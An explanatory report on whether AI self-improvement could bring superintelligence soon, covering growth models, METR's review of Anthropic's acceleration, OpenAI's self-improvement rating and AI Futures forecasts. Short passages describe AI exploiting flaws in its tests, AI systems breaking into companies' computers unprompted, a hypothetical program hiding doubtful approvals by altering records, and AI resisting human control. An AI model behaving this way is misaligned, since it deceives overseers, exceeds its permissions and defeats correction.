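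For the actual figure, they compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points less. When the older model came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that is

ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09

or about 9 percent a point. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise almost twelvefold. Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, since it comes from employees' own impressions. They conclude that AI progress is not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration.

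The calculation is sensitive to r. The threshold would fall to 11 percent, only a little above the estimated return, if r were 1.39, the ratio of Chan and colleagues' averages, and would rise to 22 percent if r were 0.7. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding with AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would lower r unless progress in algorithms has sped up too.

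An average over 16 points could also hide a recent increase. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4. The recent return would be ln 2 / 4, or 17 percent a point, and we would already have passed the threshold. No published data show that this has happened, but Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising. In a research note for METR (2026), two of them call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

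The overall pace of AI progress wouldn't be enough to tell whether AI had crossed this threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the threshold with a number like the reproduction number of a disease. When it is above 1, each improvement leads to an even larger amount of further improvement. AI could cross the threshold before anyone notices an acceleration, and it could also improve rapidly without crossing it, for instance because companies are buying more chips. If a − b is 0.2 and the first doubling takes a year, the second takes 10.4 months, a difference of seven weeks that would be hard to detect with today's benchmarks.

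In METR's 2025 forecasting exercise, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that the growth of effective computing power (chips multiplied by software efficiency) would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster gave 8 percent. These forecasts predate the coding agents of 2026, which are the main reason to think the feedback has strengthened.

### Four routes from AGI to superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes four ways to get from AGI to superintelligence, one of which is feedback from AI research. It defines AGI as AI with roughly the ability of a median person at most mental tasks. It defines superintelligence as AI that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and do so perhaps ten times as fast.

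| Route | How it could produce superintelligence | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Developers train larger models on more data with more computing power | How much ability each increase in scale will add |
| New methods | Researchers replace or substantially change today's neural networks | Nobody can predict breakthroughs |
| Collectives | Many human-level AI systems work together like a company or a research field | Which problems groups can solve better than their members |
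| Recursive improvement | AI systems improve the next AI systems | Whether the process accelerates or fades |

The routes can run in parallel, and progress on one can help the others. The report also describes recursive improvement more broadly than the equation does. Besides writing better code for their successors, AI systems might leave behind proofs, tools and training data that save later systems work. They might also become more efficient by specialising, and use the saved computing power to run more specialists.

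Scaling alone could be fast. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold, investment grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these trends multiply effective computing power by 11.25 a year, which they round down to 10. At that rate it would grow a thousandfold in three years, even if AI systems did none of the research.

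If investment stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would still cut the cost of a given AI task by at least a factor of four every year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Even if individual AI systems never got much beyond human level, companies could eventually afford to run millions of them. Whether those millions could outperform a large organisation of people depends on the work. A search through drug candidates is easy to split up, but adding more workers may not speed up a proof that needs a single insight.

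A gap of several decades would require scaling, new methods, collectives and recursive improvement to all stall or slow considerably. But they depend on some of the same things, such as chips, money and good ways to judge results, so one shortage could hold back several at once.

### Reasons to expect a long gap

Genewein and colleagues list seven possible frictions: a shortage of good training data, rising demands for money and natural resources, limits of today's neural networks, the growing difficulty of research, AI's dependence on human concepts, the problem of evaluating superhuman work, and a deliberate slowdown. They don't claim to know which would slow AI down and which would stop it for years.

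The most serious objection to a software explosion is that researchers need computing power for experiments. Epoch AI estimated that about 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. A million new AI researchers could propose many more experiments, but they couldn't run them all on the same chips.

This changes the equation. Suppose research effort grows with the square root of the number of researchers and the square root of the computing power for experiments. If the number of chips stays fixed, a thousand times as many researchers increase research effort only about 32-fold. The condition for acceleration becomes

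a / 2 > b

With the historical averages, a/2 is 0.70 and b is 1.01, so growth fades. Growth would keep accelerating only if the exponent on researchers were above 1.01/1.40, or 0.72, rather than 0.5. This assumes that the historical figure for a reflects the combined growth of researchers and chips. It probably does to some extent, because both were growing when Ho and Whitfill's data were recorded.

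Eth and Davidson reply that with more efficient algorithms, experiments also need less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them. This argument holds if small experiments remain informative. If an experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest training run, efficiency doesn't help, because companies use the same gains to train larger models. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and AI might get better at such predictions. But some algorithms, including the transformer behind today's language models, bring large gains only with a lot of computing power. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far researchers can substitute for chips, but their results were inconclusive.

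Some experiments also take time no matter how many researchers there are. Training a leading model, for example, can take three months or more. If each doubling in Chan and colleagues' example required a new three-month training run, no doubling could take less than three months. The first two would take 4.5 and 3.4 months and the other eight three months each, so all ten would take about 2.7 years instead of 1.5. That adds about a year rather than decades, and the delay could be shorter because companies can keep improving a model after its initial training and more efficient algorithms can shorten the next run.

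Physical tests could cause longer delays, because making better chips requires factories and chemical reactions take time. Genewein and colleagues connect this to a deeper worry that AI systems trained on human writing may be unable to form new concepts. They doubt that a modern model trained only on science from before Newton could have worked out general relativity. If superintelligence has to discover new concepts through physical experiments, the speed of those experiments will limit how fast it can improve.

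The best reply is that AI research happens almost entirely on computers, so AI could become superhuman at programming, mathematics and the design of AI systems before it had to wait for laboratory experiments. But superintelligence, as usually defined, must surpass people at nearly all mental work, including chemistry and medicine. The need for physical testing is therefore a better argument for a long delay between superhuman AI researchers and full superintelligence than for a slow start to the intelligence explosion.

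Research in general also gets harder as a field matures. According to the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to orchard robots that can reach only the low apples. The agents can quickly find easy improvements, such as small gains in a program's speed, but then run out of improvements they can make.

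Genewein and colleagues reply that AI companies could add AI systems that do research much faster than chip makers could hire people. A company could run 18 times as many within hours by moving computing power from other work, or within weeks by installing new chips. If effective computing power keeps growing tenfold a year, that growth would support the 18-fold increase in about 15 months. This answers the claim that companies would run out of researchers, but not Cunningham and Shetty's argument, because adding AI systems that can solve only the easier problems won't solve the harder ones.

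Tasks that resist automation could also hold back the rest. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each using half the computing power. If AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient and can't improve the other, the total falls to

50 + 0.5 = 50.5 percent

and training becomes only about twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Progress looks explosive while AI is improving the easy part and then stalls on the hard part. A model by Davidson, Basil Halperin and others shows that growth can still become explosive if AI automates the remaining research tasks quickly enough, in hardware as well as software. But it is a result about what could happen in theory, and nobody has good data on which tasks will resist automation or for how long.

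Evaluation is a likely candidate for such a task. Judgment is already harder to test than code, and the problem gets worse once AI surpasses the people who write the tests. AI might then learn to exploit flaws in its tests instead of becoming more capable. Data could have a similar effect outside mathematics and coding. In biology, for example, checking one answer may require months of laboratory work. Both problems suggest that AI would improve quickly in a few subjects and slowly in the rest. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, but that it could spread to other subjects if, for example, AI discovered an algorithm that learns new subjects from very few examples.

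Genewein and colleagues cite the philosopher David Thorstad's objection that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption. Growth keeps accelerating only if a stays above b through every doubling, even as the easy discoveries run out and software gets closer to its limits. Chan and colleagues agree that r must eventually fall below 1. This is a good reason to reject the equation's infinite growth and any argument that relies on it.

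A fall in a − b during the takeoff is a weaker reason to expect a long gap, because a takeoff may need only a limited number of doublings. If a − b starts at 0.39, with a first doubling of 4.5 months, and falls to −0.2 after the sixth doubling, ten doublings (a roughly thousandfold improvement) take about 22 months instead of 18. The fall would delay superintelligence by decades only if it came almost at the start, or if superintelligence required far more than a thousandfold improvement.

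A lack of money may limit AI progress before a lack of ideas does. If AI investment made up 2 percent of a country's economic output and grew 2.5-fold a year while the economy stood still, it would equal the entire output in a little over four years. Scaling at the recent pace therefore can't continue for long unless AI makes the economy grow much faster. That might happen, because a company that earns more from AI can buy more chips and build better AI. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as another feedback loop, but expect it to be slower than the one through software.

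People could also decide to slow AI down. American developers cancelled at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition, and a serious accident could lead governments to restrict AI research directly. Genewein and colleagues note that competition between companies and countries discourages slowing down. A growth model can't predict whether a slowdown would happen, so even accurate estimates of a and b would give only the length of a takeoff that nobody tried to slow.

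### Whether AI research or other work comes first

The equation applies once AI does the research, which could happen before or after AI does most other work. Chan and colleagues think AI research may well be automated first, because it is almost entirely digital and has many clear measures of success. Automating it would also give a company a large advantage over its competitors, and AI companies know their own work better than anyone else's. Chan and colleagues add that if AI's time horizon keeps doubling about every three months, then by mid-2028 AI could do research projects that take a person several months.

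Writers at Epoch AI have argued that AI will automate work across the economy before it automates AI research. They could accept Chan and colleagues' growth equation and still expect this order, because much of the disagreement is about what AI research requires.

If AI research mainly consists of writing code, running experiments and keeping whatever improves the score, AI could master it while remaining poor at ordinary office work. If it also requires choosing promising directions, noticing that a result is wrong and managing a project for months, an AI that could do it could probably do most office jobs too. Recent evidence partly supports both views. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI generally beats people given 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but rarely solves complex debugging problems. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research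 debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

The two sides also need different assumptions about what limits progress. If the main limit is a lack of good researchers, a company can automate its own research and pull ahead using chips it already has. If the main limit is computing power, the company needs revenue to buy more chips, and the largest source of revenue is selling AI to do other people's work. Broad automation would then come first and pay for the later stages of AI research. The question about experiments therefore affects the order of events as well as the speed of the takeoff.

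Separating feasibility from adoption resolves part of the disagreement. An AI company can use a new model in its research on the day it finishes training, while an accounting firm may take years to adopt it. Even if AI became able to do accounting and AI research in the same month, it would probably be doing most AI research before it was doing most accounting. The case for broad automation coming first is therefore stronger for what AI will be able to do than for what it will actually be doing.

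The order also depends on the threshold for job automation. The explosion in the equation requires AI to do nearly all AI research, because a few tasks left to people can slow down everything else. Gates could mean only a tenth of all work by "a lot of jobs." AI could reach that level while AI companies still needed human researchers for the hardest decisions, so Gates could be right about the order even if Chan and colleagues are right about most work.

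Even if AI research comes first, Gates's order fails only if superintelligence follows before other work catches up. The possible outcomes are:

| | Feedback accelerates | Feedback fades |
|---|---|---|
| AI research comes first | Superintelligence may arrive while most people still have their jobs | AI companies automate early, other employers follow, and superintelligence takes longer |
| Other work comes first | AI does many jobs, then superintelligence follows within a few years | AI does many jobs, and superintelligence may take decades |

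Gates's 2015 answer fits best if AI automates other work before AI research and if the feedback from AI improving AI fades. Cunningham and colleagues' 9 percent figure gives some support to the idea that the feedback fades, but it applies to AI that still works alongside human researchers. The best evidence that other work will be automated first is AI's trouble with debugging and judgment, but these weaknesses also hold it back in ordinary jobs. If AI overcomes them, it could become able to do AI research and most office work at about the same time, and AI companies would be the first employers to use it.

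## Measurements inside AI companies and the forecasts built on them

Anthropic and OpenAI already give much of their research work to their own models, and in 2026 both published figures on how much. METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic. It concluded in November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. Five days later, the AI Futures Project brought forward its forecast for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. If that forecast is right, the time between job-automating AI and superintelligence could be a few years rather than the few decades Gates expects.

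### What Anthropic and OpenAI count

Anthropic grades its research and development work by how much of it Claude does. In September 2026 it said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of this work, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The figure is Anthropic's assessment of its own product, based on grades assigned by its own models.

Two figures can support very different forecasts. If Claude's share keeps growing by 25 points every six months, it reaches 100 percent in early 2028. If the share follows an S-curve, with the odds growing as fast as they did between February and August, it passes 90 percent by about February 2027. Benjamin Todd's extrapolation falls in between. He expects Claude to lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and thinks near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the extrapolation in *AI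 R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement).

Leading a quarter of the work also doesn't mean making a quarter of the progress. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Claude may therefore lead many tasks while people still make the most important decisions.

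OpenAI measures how much its researchers use coding agents. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the agents do 3.1 workdays of work for every eight hours of human work. In June, they had still done less total work than the people. The table shows what a researcher's daily use would cost at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The September figures are calculated from the percentage increases OpenAI gave for October.

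| Researcher | Mid-August 2026 | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | over $600 | about $1,480 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | over $7,000 | about $11,200 | $23,000 |

These figures measure inputs to research, and progress may grow much more slowly. A researcher who sets ten agents to work on the same problem and throws away nine of the answers uses ten times as much AI for one result. The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, but by then OpenAI's researchers had more computing power as well as better agents. Agents helped at more stages of research as the year went on, but they still rarely did high-level planning.

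A survey question comes closer to measuring the agents' value. OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its staff. A team that would accept 60 people with agents in place of 100 without them must think that agents multiply each person's work by at least

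100 / 60 ≈ 1.7

This is still a hypothetical trade, and nobody had to give up any colleagues.

### The "High" rating for GPT-6.2 Astra

In November OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, making it the first publicly released OpenAI model to reach that level. The companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, did not reach it. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes Astra's rating from its system card, OpenAI's description of the model's tests and risks.

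Under the rules OpenAI published in April 2025, a model rated High helps roughly as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The next level, Critical, requires something close to fully automated AI research. The new rating is therefore compatible with people still running the research.

OpenAI tested whether the models could find out why past research experiments had failed, write faster programs for one of its chips, shorten the training of a small language model, improve an already trained model, and do well in machine-learning competitions. Astra improved enormously at shortening the small model's training and was the only model to cross the threshold, but it scored only slightly higher than Sol on OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

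OpenAI set the threshold, ran these tests and decided the self-improvement rating. A model rated as meeting the threshold needs stricter safeguards, which gave OpenAI some reason not to assign that rating. Outside groups tested the models' abilities in biology and cyberattacks, but those tests were not an independent check of the self-improvement rating. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's tests give an incomplete picture, but a good enough one when combined with the company's experience of using the model.

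### How much faster AI makes researchers

METR has run experiments to measure how AI affects programmers' speed. In early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer on their tasks when they could use AI, even though they believed it had made them faster. In a later experiment, which METR (2026) described in February, developers from the original group took 18 percent less time with AI and newly recruited ones 4 percent less. Both of these later estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect. Developers who expected AI to help a lot were also less willing to take part or submit some of their tasks, so the true gain was probably larger.

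Anthropic has reported a much larger change, with its typical engineer merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warned that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what eight times as much code implies about research. Kwa (2026) assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. A simple formula shows how such a calculation can work:

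output = code^α × other work^(1−α)

where α is the share of the work that consists of coding. If the code grows eightfold and everything else stays the same, output doubles when α is a third and grows 2.8-fold when it is a half. A smaller share would give a smaller gain, and so would wordier code. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

Anthropic's employees report the largest gains. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls on the company's Slack, employees using its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. This was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's speed-up does not carry over to the whole company.

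In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's use of staff surveys, objecting to the sample size and the framing of the questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

| Evidence | Gain in a person's productivity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| METR's experiment, returning developers | 1.2 times | Developers who expected AI to help most were less likely to take part |
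| OpenAI's survey about trading staff for agents | at least 1.7 times | Hypothetical choice |
| Kwa's estimate from Anthropic's code | more than 2 times | Assumes that code is as good and as concise as before |
| Anthropic's Slack polls, October 2026 | about 12 times | Quick guesses by employees |

AI improved a lot between METR's experiment and the Slack polls, so some of this range reflects progress. But OpenAI published its survey within weeks of the October polls, and its researchers also had agents close to the best available. The sevenfold difference between 1.7 and 12 is therefore probably due more to differences in the questions than to differences between the two companies' models.

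### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Because individual productivity is hard to measure, METR looked at how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its researchers examined benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, training methods, computing power, staff numbers, code output and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. Kelvin Chan and Kaitlyn Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

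METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and compared two periods:

acceleration = (points per year since October 2025) / (points per year before October 2025)

Anthropic's progress was an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. After weighing the other evidence, METR put the current pace of progress on well-specified tasks at around twice the pace between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

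The unreleased models affect this result. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to the Indian Express. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, which left out the newest internal models, had reported an acceleration of 1.7. Mowshowitz points out that from the released models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change in pace. The internal models make that argument much harder to defend.

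METR concluded from the interviews, surveys and internal data that AI was probably responsible for most of Anthropic's current acceleration. Infobae reports METR's estimate as about 80 percent, which METR called very uncertain. METR was confident that Anthropic had not sped up by expanding its training compute faster than before. Employees said AI helped mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that work done entirely by AI would soon matter more.

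METR also found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. But it had little confidence in this conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public. It removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, as well as the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could still publish its conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had redacted the report. McCandlish said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to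 check.

The published confidence interval therefore covers only part of the uncertainty. It describes how precisely METR could measure the change in benchmark scores, but the claim about AI's role depends on a judgement, and outsiders cannot see the best evidence for it. That judgement is more credible than a company's own claim because METR is independent and because, according to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

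### Other causes, and Anthropic's September statement

The speed-up has several possible causes besides AI. METR thought that other causes had played a large role in late 2025, and that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make any normal year look fast. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on Epoch's index and has since caught up. Some of its faster progress may therefore come from gaining methods and resources that OpenAI already had.

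A new method can also speed up progress, whether or not AI helped to invent it. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic already had such models during the period METR used for comparison, so they cannot easily explain a further doubling after October 2025.

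The choice of benchmarks could also exaggerate the acceleration. Anthropic's index consists of tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and training improves performance most on tasks of this kind. METR was less sure how far the acceleration extends to messier work.

In September, Anthropic had said that it saw no sustained doubling of the pace of progress caused by AI. This sounds like a contradiction of METR's report, but the central estimates are compatible. If 80 percent of the acceleration comes from AI, then AI alone raises the pace to

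1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

times the earlier rate, which is less than double. METR also had results from a model whose training finished only in September or October. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5.

METR and Anthropic may still disagree about how close Anthropic is to the limits in its own safety policy. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, as saying that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is wide enough that Anthropic could be on either side of that threshold. Anthropic has promised to publish its own analysis, including where it stands against the policy.

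### How the AI Futures model works

The AI Futures Project used a model of how AI companies automate their research to turn METR's estimate into dates. In the model's coding stage, AI takes over more of the programming until the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project calls AI at this level an Automated Coder. At this stage, people still decide which experiments are worth running.

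In the next stage, AI learns to choose good experiments, a skill the project calls research taste. Better taste lets a company learn more from the same computing power. This stage ends with the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), the level at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than only the best human ones. These AI researchers then improve their successors until AI surpasses top experts at virtually all tasks, and eventually becomes superintelligent.

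The feedback in the growth equation operates across all the stages, but this model treats coding and judgement separately. Its users must estimate how quickly computing power will grow, how quickly AI's research taste will improve, and how far extra labour can make up for a shortage of experiments. In August 2026 the project also added the time a company needs to train an AI system before it can benefit from better software, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model's forecasts.

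The model also needs to know how capable an Automated Coder has to be. The project originally estimated this from METR's time horizons, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge serious problems with that. Nobody knows which horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite one would. They added two other methods, one using AI companies' revenue and the other using how much AI speeds up software engineers. They prefer the last of these and give a simple version of it:

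speed-up after t months = 1 + (u − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Here u is the speed-up today and d is the number of months in which the extra part, u − 1, doubles. Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates in August were a speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a speed-up of 20 for an Automated Coder. The extra part then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Changing his estimates gives different dates:

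| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | spring 2030 |

Kokotajlo regards 1.04, the smaller gain in METR's experiments, as roughly the lowest plausible value. Starting there delays the date by only about two years, because exponential growth soon makes up for a low start. The doubling time comes largely from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose reported speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, that is a doubling about every two months. The three forecasters lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was unusually strong for its date. Kokotajlo chose five months because he deferred to researchers who thought growth was slower.

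If employees always exaggerate by the same proportion, the growth rate may still be about right. But if they exaggerate more with each new model, the growth rate is also too high, and the formula carries that error through several doublings.

### From AI 2027 to November 2026

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes a superhuman programmer in March 2027 and superintelligent around the end of that year. In December 2025, their AI Futures Project released the AI Futures model, which predicted that coding would be fully automated about three years later than their previous model had. The estimate changed mainly because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before it could fully automate coding.

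| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder in the *AI 2027* scenario | March 2027 |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding | About three years later than in the previous model |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder, medians | Kokotajlo November 2027, Halstead January 2029, Lifland January 2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR, Kokotajlo's forecast | 50% chance before 2029 |
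| November 2026 | SAR, all the authors | Likely in 2027 |

The August medians came with wide uncertainty. Lifland gave a 10 percent chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10 percent chance that it would arrive after October 2070. At that time, the three thought real progress was 70 to 90 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*. By 10 November, Lifland and colleagues thought the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

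METR's report was the most important reason for the change. The forecasters published within five days because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors. Their dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. On this forecast, AI would become able to do nearly every office job within months of becoming a superhuman researcher, while most firms would still be working out how to use the previous generation of AI. The model leaves almost no time between human-level AI in office work and the start of the final stage towards superintelligence.

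### Why a 1.7-fold speed-up changed the forecast so much

A company that makes its employees 1.7 times as productive speeds up AI progress by much less than 1.7 times. Some progress comes from more computing power, which doesn't grow faster when researchers work faster. Extra research labour also has diminishing returns when the number of experiments is limited.

A rough calculation shows the difference. Suppose half of normal progress comes from software and half from computing power, and AI speeds up only the software half. For total progress to be 1.7 times as fast, software progress must speed up by a factor s, where

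0.5 × s + 0.5 = 1.7, so s = 2.4

Suppose too that software progress grows with the square root of research labour while computing power for experiments stays the same. The company would then need almost six times (2.4²) as much labour. A productivity gain of that size would be well above the 1.7 that OpenAI's survey implies, but only half of what Anthropic's staff reported.

The same arithmetic explains why careful observers had expected less. In the summer Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, privately estimated that AI made research labour 1.7 times as productive. That would make total progress only about 1.15 times as fast, the bottom of the 1.15 to 1.3 range he expected for this year. If METR is right about both the acceleration and AI's share in it, either researchers have gained far more from AI than experiments have found, or labour matters more to progress than this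 calculation assumes. If neither is true, other causes must explain more of the acceleration than METR thinks.

The speed-up also came much sooner than the AI Futures model had allowed for. Even with Kokotajlo's estimates, the most aggressive of the three, the model had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. Lifland and colleagues therefore kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. In these futures, AI usually has much better research judgement already, and the median date for SAR is February 2027. They also tried several simpler methods:

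| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Model runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Rise in the speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's graph of how far it has automated its work | Late 2027 |
| Staff reports of productivity | Mid-2028 |

With the added requirement of a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the model gave later dates than February, because if a company had already reached 1.2 by then, its speed-up must have grown more slowly since. A separate, simple model by Tom Davidson gives superintelligence in about a year if software improvements alone can sustain an intelligence explosion.

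The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent. They rely heavily on data from one company over about a year, and several use the same benchmark index or the same employees' opinions. If Anthropic's index overstates progress, most of the forecast dates will be too early.

Filtering the simulations also treats METR's estimate as more certain than it is. Suppose someone gives a 4 percent chance to a world where AI has sped up progress 1.7-fold and 96 percent to one where the speed-up is much smaller. If METR's findings are ten times as likely in the fast world, the probability of the fast world becomes

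(0.04 × 10) / (0.04 × 10 + 0.96) ≈ 29 percent

If they are fifty times as likely, it becomes 68 percent. A reader who trusts METR's judgement of the redacted evidence should therefore move a long way towards the AI Futures Project's view, while one who thinks catching up with OpenAI explains much of the change should move less. The forecasters also considered other evidence rather than simply adopting the model's median. But they have not established why their model was so wrong, and a mistaken model may give poor dates even after they adjust it to fit the latest figure.

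### Objections to the 2027 date

The project's models have drawn criticism since *AI 2027* appeared. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) objected most strongly to an assumption that each doubling of AI's time horizon might take 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take only

4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

however short the horizon is at the start. The table shows how long AI would then need to reach a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year.

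| Horizon at the start | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 76 months | 37 months |
| 1 hour | 49 months | 31 months |

If each doubling takes the same time, a model that starts with a horizon one sixtieth as long arrives 27 months later. If each doubling takes less time than the last, it arrives only about six months later. The date therefore depends largely on the assumption about doubling times and hardly at all on the measured ability of today's AI. This is a serious flaw in a forecast meant to be based on measurements, and the project partly conceded it by later expressing doubts about time horizons. The objection is weaker against the November forecast, which depends less on time horizons. The broader complaint, that a complicated model can produce precise dates from untested assumptions, still applies.

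Thomas Kwa built a simpler, eight-parameter version of the AI Futures model. According to METR's *Notes*, its February 2026 forecast was that AI would do 99 percent of AI research and development in about 2032. The forecast predates most of the evidence that changed the project's view, but it shows that someone could accept a similar account of how research becomes automated and still expect automation to take years longer.

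Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to produce an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply a smaller shortfall. They estimated a return of 9 percent per index point against a threshold of 15 percent, though they suspected that 9 was too high. Both estimates predate METR's report on Anthropic.

Even a tenfold shortfall might not last long. If AI's contribution rose from a 1.2-fold speed-up in May to 1.7-fold in November, the extra progress it caused grew from 20 to 70 percent, or 3.5-fold in six months. At that rate, it would grow fivefold in about eight months and tenfold in about eleven. But a growth rate based on two uncertain estimates is weak evidence for a forecast, and extra progress is only a rough measure of how strong the feedback is. Naam's stronger point is that a company can speed up considerably without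 setting off an intelligence explosion. If its pace doubled once and then held steady, it would reach every later milestone sooner, but its progress would not keep accelerating.

Mowshowitz accepts that progress has roughly doubled and says this changed his mind only a little, because he had already expected it. He writes that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but he does not think this is inevitable. He notes that the estimates could be wrong, bottlenecks could appear, or automated research could have less effect than people expect. AI companies could also choose to stop, or governments could force them to.

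Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for a deliberate slowdown in September. According to the Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him, while Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed. METR was still examining Anthropic when Amodei made the call, and METR's report shows how fast the company was moving at the time. If the companies do slow down, superhuman AI researchers could arrive well after 2027 even if METR measured the current pace correctly.

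## Whether concern has to wait for superintelligence

In 2015 Gates put the danger from AI a few decades after machines began to do many jobs. Under the forecasts for 2027, that gap would be a few years at most. But the length of the gap matters for safety only if the danger starts with superintelligence. By the autumn of 2026, AI systems that hardly anyone considers superintelligent had broken into several companies' computers without being told to.

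How far that counts against Gates depends on which danger he meant. People can misuse AI, for example by having it write thousands of convincing fake invoices. An AI system can also take unauthorised action, meaning action that neither its maker nor its user wanted. A program told to clear a backlog of invoices might approve the doubtful ones and alter the records to hide it. Once somebody notices, the firm can switch the program off and repair the damage. After a lasting loss of human control, nobody could do that, because AI systems would keep acting against people's wishes and resist every attempt to stop them.

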